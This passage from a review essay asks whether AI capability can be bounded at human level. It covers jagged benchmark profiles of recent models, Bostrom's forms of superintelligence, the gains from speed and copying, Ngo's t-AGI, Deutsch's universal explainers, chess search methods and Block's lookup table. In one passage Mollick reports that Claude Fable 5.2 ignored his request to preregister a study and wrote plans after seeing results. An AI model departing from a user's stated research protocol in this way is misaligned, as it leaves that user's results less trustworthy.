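OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to be an example. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in another. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* explains that the standard setup lets the model keep notes of its choice, while the other also preserves its internal reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model itself was the same in both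 runs.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on the overall reading as an upper limit. If only one serious weakness keeps a system within the human range, a better memory or a new tool could take it well outside that range without any improvement in its other skills.

### How jagged were the strongest systems of late 2026?

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither of them specified a definition or a test, and compares Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed. Its scores varied widely:

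| Test | Type of task | Astra's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automating workflows with several steps | 41.4% |

Human workers might also score badly on AutomationBench, so a low percentage does not mean that Astra is worse than a person. Astra scores lower on some tests than on others, but only a human result on the same test can show whether Astra is above or below human level.

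Human testers solve essentially all of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, so Astra was clearly behind them in the standard setup. In the other setup, it solved nearly all of them and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it took 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. Earlier in 2026, when leading systems could not master any of these puzzles, the test's creator, François Chollet, told The Indian Express that AI has "a lot of different skills" but no general intelligence. Astra's result weakens that argument considerably, since the test is meant to measure how well a system learns something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, cautions that the result does not prove AGI because the environments are closed and follow fixed rules.

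For some of the older proposals, including Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society could cite results only from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI, it concluded that the published evidence does not yet establish that Astra is an AGI. Astra might still pass those tests. The AGI Society also warns against adding up different systems' achievements. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous mathematical problem about the motion of fluids, but a more capable internal model produced it, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

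Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a slightly later model, is uneven in a different way. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an article in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick says the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Fable turned a small keyboard with light-up keys into a games console on its first attempt, although he could find no public instructions for this. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had submitted it.

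Fable's weaknesses were mostly in taste, judgment and editing. Mollick asked it to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors, but the first version was joyless and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. Fable fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

He also had Fable do an original study of what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. On a first read, he thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable had added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Fable also had not preregistered the study as he had asked, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

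These are one person's impressions, and Mollick was sometimes unsure whether Fable or a vague request had caused a fault. Still, an expert who wrote a paper this good would normally know that readers don't want 182 pages. The improvement over earlier models was also uneven. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger thezvi recommends Fable 5.2 for very difficult or complex work but expects it to be no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

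#### A profile of eight abilities

Prunty and colleagues tried to measure the abilities behind results like these. They had two AI models rate about 19,500 test questions on how much they require various mental abilities. They gave the questions to six systems from Google and OpenAI and used a statistical model to estimate how strong each system is in each ability, based on which questions it got right. The estimates use a logarithmic scale, on which each extra point means an ability about 2.7 times as strong.

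| Ability | Average estimate for the six systems | Accuracy on questions that need it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual knowledge | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social understanding | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Memory for events | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
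| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The order of the abilities is more believable than the size of the gaps between them. Taken literally, the estimates mean that the first ability is about 200 times as strong as the last, which probably overstates the difference, because accuracy varies far less than the estimates do. Most questions need several abilities at once, so it is hard to estimate statistically which one caused a failure, especially for the three at the bottom of the table. The estimate for factual knowledge is also higher than the demand of even the hardest question.

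The study has no human results, so it cannot show which of these abilities are above human level. It also does not include Astra, Fable or any other leading model of late 2026. The strongest system in it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 4.25 for planning, while the next best scored 2.37, so planning may already be a much smaller weakness in newer models.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

An overall score is useful for describing people because their abilities correlate, so someone's results on a few tests help predict their results on others. If the abilities of AI models also correlated, a single score might be useful for describing them too.

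Mathur and colleagues compared how 30 versions of 19 models performed on their scientific questions and on a similar test of general creativity. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. Differences in general creativity therefore account for about 58 per cent (0.76 squared) of the variation in scientific creativity. The remaining variation is large enough to change the ranking. OpenAI's models made big gains in general creativity but seemed to level off on the scientific questions, while Anthropic's did better on science than their general creativity would suggest. The two tests are very similar, and several of the 30 versions are the same model with different settings, so this is not strong evidence about abilities in general.

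Even a strong correlation would not show that the models have a general ability that causes all their other abilities. Newer models tend to be trained with more computing power and better data, which could improve many unrelated skills at once.

A correlation across models also says nothing about how any of them compares with a person. Suppose a person scores 100 in both mathematics and planning, and three models have these scores:

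| | Mathematics | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 300 | 30 |
| Model B | 400 | 40 |
| Model C | 500 | 50 |

The models' two scores are perfectly correlated, so a single number is enough to rank them. But every model scores far above the person in mathematics and far below the person in planning. The results of Prunty and colleagues look somewhat like this, because their six systems differed in overall level but had similarly shaped profiles.

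A single score can therefore work well for comparing AI models with each other but poorly for comparing them with people. The comparison with a person also depends on how far strengths may offset weaknesses. Prunty and colleagues rate a system's suitability for a job using the geometric mean, which penalises low scores more than an ordinary average does. With equal weights, the earlier system that scored 300, 100 and 50 gets 114 instead of 150, compared with a person's 100. The right average depends on the task. In a quiz, strong subjects make up for weak ones, but a surgeon's brilliant memory doesn't make up for unsteady hands.

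## Does a human-level system become superhuman when it is faster, works longer or is copied?

Suppose developers built a system that exactly matched one competent person at every task. They could still run it on faster computers, leave it working day and night, or start a thousand copies of it. They could then get much more done with it, even though the system would not know anything new or think in a different way.

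Whether greater speed makes the system more capable depends partly on how much time it has. If a translation takes a person ten hours, a system that works ten times as fast finishes it in one. Both can finish within a day, but only the system can meet a two-hour deadline. Speed can also make the work better. If two chess players are equally good but one has ten times as long to think about each move, that player will probably win most games.

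### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in a 2014 book, and *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes his definitions. A *speed superintelligence* "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

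Quality is the hardest of these to picture. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, he means a mind that can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, and he compares the gap to that between humans and other animals. Presumably, neither a thousand dogs nor one dog that thought a thousand times as fast would learn to read.

Faster computers lead most directly to speed superintelligence, and copying to collective superintelligence. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. An AI would not necessarily think ten million times as fast as a person, because, as Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out, the brain does far more in parallel and clock speed alone does not determine performance.

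Speed is more widely useful than copying. The guide *Superintelligence 5* observes that a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one. A group needs work that its members can divide, and they have to spend time communicating. The guide suggests that a single fast mind could therefore do anything a comparable group could. A group may still have an advantage because its members often have different knowledge and approaches, although a fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

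Bostrom also argues that each of the three forms could eventually lead to the others. For example, a system with ordinary human abilities and a lot of time could do AI research and design something smarter than itself. Anyone who limits only the quality of a system's thinking would therefore still have to worry about what it does with more time.

### What computers add

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve:

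| Advantage | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Input and output speed | Reading several books in seconds |
| Processing speed | Thinking faster, or following many lines of thought at once |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in mind than a person can |
| Moving between machines | Switching to a more powerful computer, perhaps without stopping |
| Exact copying | Starting, pausing and restoring copies, including everything they remember |
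| Sharing experience | Learning directly from what other copies have done |

A larger memory changes a system's own abilities, so the system is no longer exactly human-level. Copying leaves each individual system unchanged, but it can still have an enormous effect because a copy includes what the original has learned. A firm that needs a year to train an accountant needs a thousand person-years to train a thousand. If it instead spends a year training an AI system to do the job, it can run a thousand trained copies as soon as it has enough computers.

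These advantages may have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues report an argument that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information, which forces them to compress what they know into useful abstractions. On this view, a machine with fast input and output might never need to do so. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems some of these abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

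### A hundred thousand person-years in one year

Genewein and colleagues use a definition of superintelligence that requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. The system should also be faster than the experts, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

It is surprisingly easy to supply this much labour without any improvement in the quality of the thinking. Ten thousand experts working for ten years put in 100,000 person-years. Ten thousand copies of a system that works at ten times human speed put in the same amount in one year:

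10,000 copies × 10 × 1 year = 100,000 person-years

The copies might not have to be that fast. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a copy that never stopped would need to work only about 2.3 times as fast as a person to do ten years of full-time work in one year.

Cost is likely to become less of an obstacle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends in hardware and software continue, the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall by at least a factor of four a year. At that rate, a developer who can afford to run 100 copies today could run about 100,000 for the same money in five years. The trends might slow, however. More advanced systems might also need much more computing power, but that would not make it more expensive to run a system that stays the same.

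The sum shows that the labour is available, but it rests on several assumptions. The first is that every copy is as good as an expert. Ten thousand people of median ability would not replace ten thousand physicists on a physics problem. Even if the copies were as good as the experts, the same amount of labour would only match the experts' result, and the definition requires the system to do better.

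For extra copies to help much, the work also has to be divisible. Ten thousand copies can split up a database and read all the parts at once, but they can't split up a proof in which every step depends on the one before. A faster system would still finish that proof sooner, while adding copies mostly wouldn't help.

The copies also have to coordinate. Ten thousand workers form almost 50 million pairs, so they cannot all keep one another informed the way five colleagues can. *Superintelligence 5* notes that companies, governments and academic fields tend to be slow compared with the people in them. Copies might coordinate better because they can exchange memories and learning directly. But the experts in the definition are also well coordinated, so the copies have to be at least as well organised as an unusually good human institution.

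Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on living organisms, economies or the weather run in real time unless researchers can simulate them precisely enough. Suppose the experts spend one of their ten years waiting for such experiments, with nothing useful to do in the meantime. The copies finish the other nine years of work in 0.9 years, but they still have to wait one year for the experiments. They need 1.9 years in total, nearly twice the target, and no increase in speed can bring the total below one year.

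Finally, the sum assumes that the copies do not all make the same mistakes. Suppose a system solves 10 per cent of a set of problems at its first attempt. Its developers give it fifty attempts at each problem and can reliably recognise a correct answer. If the system has a 10 per cent chance on every problem, at least one attempt will succeed on about 99.5 per cent of them (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). But if it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, fifty attempts are no better than one. Human experts have different educations and blind spots, so they are less likely than identical copies to fail on the same problems.

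### How much do more time and more copies help?

Little direct evidence exists on how much an AI system improves when developers change only how long it works or how many copies run. In the research-engineering tests of 2024 and 2025, AI models beat experts in short sprints but fell behind on longer projects, which suggests that the models of that period used extra time badly. Going by the reported ratios, the experts' scores grew about eight times as much as the models' between the short tests and the long ones.

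Results from 2026 suggest that how a system uses its time matters a lot. GPT-6 Astra did much better on unfamiliar games when the setup preserved its reasoning between requests. Claude's protein designs also worked somewhat more often when each target had its own session. In both cases the model already had the ability but needed suitable working conditions to show it.

Genewein and colleagues list several impressive results from very large runs. In one run, AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A programmer converting 500 lines a day would need 1,000 working days, or about four years. In another run, AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system.

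Both jobs suit copying unusually well because different copies can examine different parts of a program and run it to check many of their results. These examples do not show how well copies would work together on a problem that is hard to divide or check. Neither example includes a comparison with smaller runs, so they also do not show how much the last thousand copies contributed.

Adding scientists is roughly comparable to adding copies of a human-level system. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* said he had measured scientific progress using four lists of important advances, and that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He concluded that adding scientists now achieves almost nothing, because the scientific community cannot absorb what they produce. But he had not published the analysis. Other commenters argued that earlier scientists had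 made the easier discoveries. One, who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said his experiments had become steadily harder as researchers used up the simple ones.

Better-organised copies could avoid the problem if the first explanation is right. If the second is right, copies would face the same increasingly difficult questions as people, but could answer them sooner.

### Measuring ability in human time

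Richard Ngo (2023), in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, proposed describing a system by how long a person would need to match it. A *t-AGI* is a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. He gave examples for different lengths of time:

| Expert's time | Typical tasks |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | Recognising objects, answering trivia questions |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, looking up facts |
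| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, writing a short article, diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Writing an insightful essay, negotiating a business deal |
| 1 month | Becoming proficient in a new field, making a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit applies only to the expert. The AI can take as long as it likes and use as many copies as it likes, because Ngo thinks the main difficulty is usually whether it can do a task at all. Making a one-hour AGI ten times faster therefore does not turn it into a ten-hour AGI. It has to be able to do tasks that take an expert ten hours, without losing track of the plan along the way. (The research organisation METR has since measured AI models on a similar scale.)

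This allows a more precise upper limit, for instance that a system must do no better than an expert who has a week for the task. But the limit would still allow superhuman performance on shorter tasks. Ngo expects the first system that beats experts on tasks of length 100t to be far better than any human on tasks of length t. A system that was just about as good as experts at 100-hour projects could therefore be far better than them at one-hour tasks.

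For groups, Ngo defines a *(t, n)-AGI* as a system that beats any group of n people working together for time t. He usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that would beat all 8 billion people working together for a year. That is 8 billion person-years, or 80,000 times as many as in the example with 10,000 experts. Person-years are a useful rough measure, but they are not interchangeable. The experts could follow a group of patients for ten years, for example, which the 8 billion people could not do in one year.

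One commenter objected that the expert's time should include preparation. The physicist Ed Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second, but only because he has spent many years developing intuitions. The commenter once spent a month or two working out how to design a new type of lidar, which measures distances with laser light. After that, he could immediately list the consequences of almost any change to the design. Ngo replied that designing the lidar was a month-long task and that it would be unfair to test an AI only on questions this one expert had studied.

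Another commenter noted that learning advanced mathematics or becoming a surgeon takes more than a year, so a one-year AGI might be unable to learn a new profession. Both objections suggest that the index needs to specify what the human already knows as well as how much time they have.

### Could a machine have ideas that no person could understand?

Extra speed and copies only provide more of the same kind of thinking. The physicist David Deutsch believes there is no better kind. In his view, people are *universal explainers*, meaning they can understand anything that anyone can explain.

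Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AGI can, limited only by speed and memory, and that technology can make up for both. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he adds that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics.

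The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond the human brain, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch argues that if the brain lacks only speed or memory, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the obstacle is anything else, he considers Rees's idea equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural, because it implies that the world cannot be explained.

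#### The pencil-and-paper argument

Part of Deutsch's case rests on a well-established idea from the 1930s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an "effective method" as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, without insight or ingenuity. Every program for a Turing machine is a list of this kind. A person who had never played chess could therefore work through a chess program by hand and produce the same moves. The same is true of any other program, so a person can, in principle, calculate anything a computer can.

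In practice this can take a very long time. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions before choosing a move. A person who examined one position a minute and never slept would need 19 years to choose the same move. A game of 40 moves would take 760 years.

The argument also assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Someone who gets 5 per cent of steps wrong has only a 0.6 per cent chance of completing 100 steps correctly. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* replied that people could organise the work so that errors did not spoil it. For example, if someone with the same error rate does every step three times and accepts any answer that comes up at least twice, the chance of completing all 100 correctly rises to about 48 per cent, assuming the mistakes are independent. The work then takes three times as long.

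Having a good program matters as much as being able to follow one. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch mentions the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, and concedes that there are many examples nobody could solve within the age of the universe. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ round trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. Adding one more city multiplies the number of trips by 20, so even a machine ten times as fast would take twice as long.

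A cleverer method, which mathematicians published in 1962, solves a problem with n cities in about n² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is about 420 million steps, which the same computer could finish in under a second. The speedup comes entirely from the method. A person working by hand at one step a minute would need about 800 years with the better method, but longer than the age of the universe to check every trip.

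Computational complexity theory studies such differences. It classifies problems by the resources they require, such as time and memory (*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, 2021). *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) recommends the theory to philosophers who have concentrated on what is computable at all, but does not claim that it makes their problems disappear.

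Speed is also different from quality. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that faster hardware shortens every task by the same factor, while a better method can make particular tasks feasible. Genewein and colleagues argue that giving an exhaustive search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, and that the important gains come from searching more efficiently. Deutsch writes that chess programs have improved since Turing's first design in 1948 by concentrating on an ever smaller share of the possible moves.

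A defender of Deutsch can say that a person who learns the better method has the same advantage as the machine, which is true once somebody has found the method. A defender of Bostrom can answer that a better mind would be one that finds methods people would not have found themselves.

#### Calculating and understanding

A person can carry out a program without understanding it. A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* said that with unlimited paper and time he could compute an enormous value of a mathematical function, but that doing so would not make him understand the result. Similarly, someone who spent 19 years following a chess program's instructions would know the move but might not know why it was good.

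In the interview with Patel, Deutsch divides his argument into a part about hardware and a part about software. The pencil-and-paper argument covers the hardware. The software part is the claim that no concept is inherently beyond human comprehension. This claim does not follow from the theory of computation, and it is difficult to test because nobody can give an example of an idea that no person could have.

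Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is not very convincing either. Chimpanzees cannot learn quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural. Similarly, a world that follows ordinary physical laws throughout could have explanations that some minds understand and human minds do not. Deutsch would answer that people are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not, but that is the point in dispute.

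Patel said that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a national literacy survey and cannot do such things as add up a bank deposit slip. He asked Deutsch whether these adults could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, apart from people with brain defects, the obstacle is what they have learned and want to learn, and that they could acquire the necessary knowledge and culture. Patel found this hard to reconcile with studies of identical twins, who tend to have similar IQ scores even when they grow up in different families. Deutsch suggested that such twins might also share some unknown trait that affects how adults treat them.

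If Deutsch is right, nearly everybody can in principle understand what the greatest scientists understand, and no machine can understand anything that people can't. As an upper limit, this has the same weakness as Hassabis's idea of a brain with unlimited time and memory. It would allow a system to produce a century's worth of physics in an afternoon, because people could have reached the same results eventually.

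Deutsch's best reply, which he gave to Patel, is that if someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that this would be easy. Another commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* accepted that his future self might understand anything if extra hardware gradually became part of his mind. But he did not think his future self could explain it all to his present self, just as he could not explain advanced mathematics to himself as a small child.

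The best defense of Bostrom is that the pencil-and-paper argument does not contradict him. According to the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, he says in a note in his book that people can carry out the steps of a Turing machine. His definition of quality superintelligence requires only that people cannot do the tasks in practice.

The two views may turn out to differ more over whether people would have time to understand a machine's work than over whether they could. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If there were 500 manuscripts and a mathematician needed two weeks to understand each one, they would need about 19 years to get through them all. A computer could confirm most of the proofs much sooner, but the mathematician would still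 have to read them to find out why they worked.

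## Is how a system reasons separate from how much it can do?

Two chess players can be equally strong but reason differently about their moves. One might calculate long sequences of moves while the other relies mostly on a feeling for which squares matter, and they could still split a hundred games evenly.

Chess is convenient for studying this distinction because results measure a player's level and programmers know exactly what method they gave a program. Psychologists have to infer human players' methods from what they say and do.

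### Examining everything or examining a little

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways for a computer to choose a move. A *type A* program examines every possible continuation to a fixed depth, such as three moves by each side. It scores each position it reaches, mainly by adding up the values of the pieces (9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn), and assumes that the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's example, the program has three possible moves, and the opponent's best replies would leave it with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so it plays the first move.

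This approach quickly produces too many positions to examine. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities and three moves by each side give about a billion. Even at a million positions a second, which Shannon considered very optimistic, the program would need more than 16 minutes per move and would still play weakly.

A *type B* program follows only moves that seem worth exploring, giving priority to checks, captures and threats, and continues along each line until the position has settled. Good human players also examine only a few lines, but Shannon did not think programmers should design the machine "in our own image". Computers are fast and accurate, so he expected a good program to do more raw calculation than a person.

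Shannon also noted that a programmer can easily change how well such a program plays by changing how deeply it calculates. This adjustment doesn't change the program's method.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient algorithms made type A programs stronger. Most programs are still closer to type A, though with some selectivity. The approach Shannon had dismissed as slow and weak eventually produced programs that no human could beat.

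### How grandmasters choose a move

Between 1938 and 1943, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tested whether grandmasters win because they calculate further ahead than other players. He showed players an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move (*Thought and Choice in Chess*, 1978). In one case, which Shannon cites, a master considered only 44 positions before deciding.

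De Groot compared five grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe, with five expert players on the same position. These are the averages for each group:

| | Grandmasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking time | 9.6 minutes | 12.8 minutes |
| Different first moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Moves mentioned in total | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Greatest depth, counting each side's moves separately | 6.8 | 6.6 |

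The two groups searched to almost the same depth, but the grandmasters chose much better moves. De Groot rated four of their five moves 9 and the other 7, and he rated no expert's move above 6. He thought four of the grandmasters would almost certainly have won, and that every expert had missed the chance.

He concluded that experience lets a grandmaster see almost immediately what a position is about and where to look. Grandmasters calculate more relevant lines, though not necessarily longer ones. Shannon similarly wrote that a master knows hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, and that a program with this sort of knowledge would be much more efficient. But he thought that writing it all down for a computer would be a formidable job.

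Ten players and one position are not enough to show that search depth never matters. *Adaptive expert decision making* used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper and faster, with strong masters sometimes searching ten times as much as players in earlier studies. *Expertise in complex decision making* (Connors, Burns and Campitelli, 2011) repeated de Groot's procedure with 22 players. Grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the results supported his overall conclusion that recognising patterns matters more than search. Strong players are probably able to calculate a great deal when a position requires it, and also better at choosing what to calculate.

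### AlphaZero against Stockfish

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that DeepMind's program AlphaZero searched more selectively than its rivals, which is a more human-like method, and was stronger than they were. This suggests that reasoning in a human-like way does not keep a program near human level.

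Their opponent was Stockfish, which had won the 2016 computer championship. Stockfish scores positions using features that human experts designed and searches an enormous number of continuations. It skips those that provably cannot change its choice, and uses simple rules to skip others that seem unpromising. Deep Blue, which beat the human world champion in 1997, had a very similar design.

AlphaZero uses a neural network instead of hand-written chess knowledge. Given a position, the network estimates how promising each move is and how the game is likely to end. The program then explores continuations one at a time, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far and that it has explored little. AlphaZero learned to make these estimates by playing against itself, so nobody had to write down the thousands of standard situations that Shannon had in mind.

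| | AlphaZero | Stockfish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions examined per second | 80,000 | 70 million |
| Positions examined in one minute | 4.8 million | 4.2 billion |
| Wins in a match of 100 games | 28 | 0 |

The other 72 games were draws. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selectiveness "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search" and credit the idea to Shannon. In this match, at least, the program with the more human-like method played better, and both programs were already far better than any person.

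However, AlphaZero did not necessarily do less computation than Stockfish, because it ran on four chips built for neural networks and did much more work on each position. The match was played in 2017 with a fixed minute per move, so it does not show which approach is better today. AlphaZero is also human-like only compared with Stockfish. In a minute, it examined about 100,000 times as many positions as de Groot's master did before choosing his move.

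### Block's lookup table

Shannon mentioned another way for a machine to play chess without any search. It could have a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every possible position, then look up the current position and play the listed move. Shannon rejected this design because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a dictionary of this kind to argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether something is intelligent. He used "intelligent" to mean able to think or reason at all, not cleverer than somebody else.

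Block imagines an hour-long version of Turing's imitation game. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps the ones in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. The interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and the process repeats. The programmers might keep the replies consistent by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

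The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares this with a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once, as Black against one and White against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. He is certain to get one point out of two, an excellent result, but the grandmasters are really playing each other.

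Block thinks that a being can be intelligent without reasoning like a human. He imagines that people trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to decide from this that the Martians were not intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour does not count as intelligence.

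#### Could such a table exist?

An obvious objection is that nobody could build this machine. Block estimates that an hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences. If each sentence has 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities, the table needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. He also describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. With 50 questions, this version still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ entries, and by the sixth question it has more entries than the observable universe has particles (about 10⁸⁰).

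Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, considers how long a test a memorizing machine could pass under the laws of physics, and argues that none could pass Turing's test. Block replies to such objections that the machine only has to be logically possible, because if intelligence simply meant the capacity to reply sensibly, even an imaginary machine with that capacity would have to be intelligent.

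Another reply builds on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the task of intelligence is to prevent an explosion of search. On this view, a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block says this concedes his point, because the definition now includes a condition on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disagrees with him on different grounds, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

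For a limit on capability, it matters little which definition of "intelligence" is right. A table that held the best virologist's answer to every question would be as useful to a terrorist as the virologist, even if the table had no intelligence. In practice, though, a system that gives good answers to a very wide range of new questions cannot have stored them all, because the table would be too large. Its level of capability is therefore evidence that it does something other than look up answers, but does not show which method it uses, and there could be many.

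### When do two systems use the same method?

The answer depends on how closely we describe them. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for anything that processes information: what it computes, what procedure it follows and what hardware carries out the procedure. (These levels have nothing to do with how capable the system is.)

For example, a schoolchild and a computer can both compute the sum of two numbers. Both may start with the last digits and carry to the left, but the child works in decimal and the computer in binary. Whether they follow the same procedure depends on whether the choice of digits counts as part of it. Their hardware also differs, since the child uses a brain and a pencil and the computer uses transistors.

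A grandmaster and AlphaZero raise the same difficulty:

| Description | Grandmaster | AlphaZero | The same? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it computes | A good move | A good move | Yes |
| Procedure, in outline | Explore promising lines and judge where they lead | Explore promising lines and judge where they lead | Yes |
| Procedure, in detail | Form plans and examine perhaps dozens of positions | Update numerical estimates over millions of positions | No |
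| Hardware | Brain | Computer chips | No |

Conjecture aims to build systems that are good at chess for the same reasons as humans. It therefore needs to specify how closely a system's reasoning must match a human's. If a broad similarity is enough, AlphaZero might already qualify, even though it is superhuman. If the procedure must match in detail, AlphaZero clearly fails, but developers would need to know much more about how people think before they could build a system that qualifies.

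Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that if the definition of a mental ability includes its physical implementation in humans, a silicon computer cannot have that ability, whatever experiments show. They recommend comparing the procedures that people and machines use and leaving out the hardware.

### Is the human method a fair standard?

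Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often judge language models too harshly because the models are not like people. Their argument relies on the distinction between *performance*, which is how well a system does on a test, and *competence*, which is what it can do under ideal conditions. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and the psychologist Chaz Firestone has applied it to comparisons between humans and machines. Performance doesn't always reflect competence, since a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it because of nerves.

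When psychologists test people, they consider that someone may do well without having the ability being tested, or do badly despite having it. According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers who test language models use this distinction between performance and ability almost exclusively to question good results. They seldom ask whether a model failed for a reason unrelated to the ability they wanted to test.

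Lakretz and colleagues found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in difficult sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "the keys that the man near the doors is holding are rusty". But Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more layers of clauses than the people had seen.

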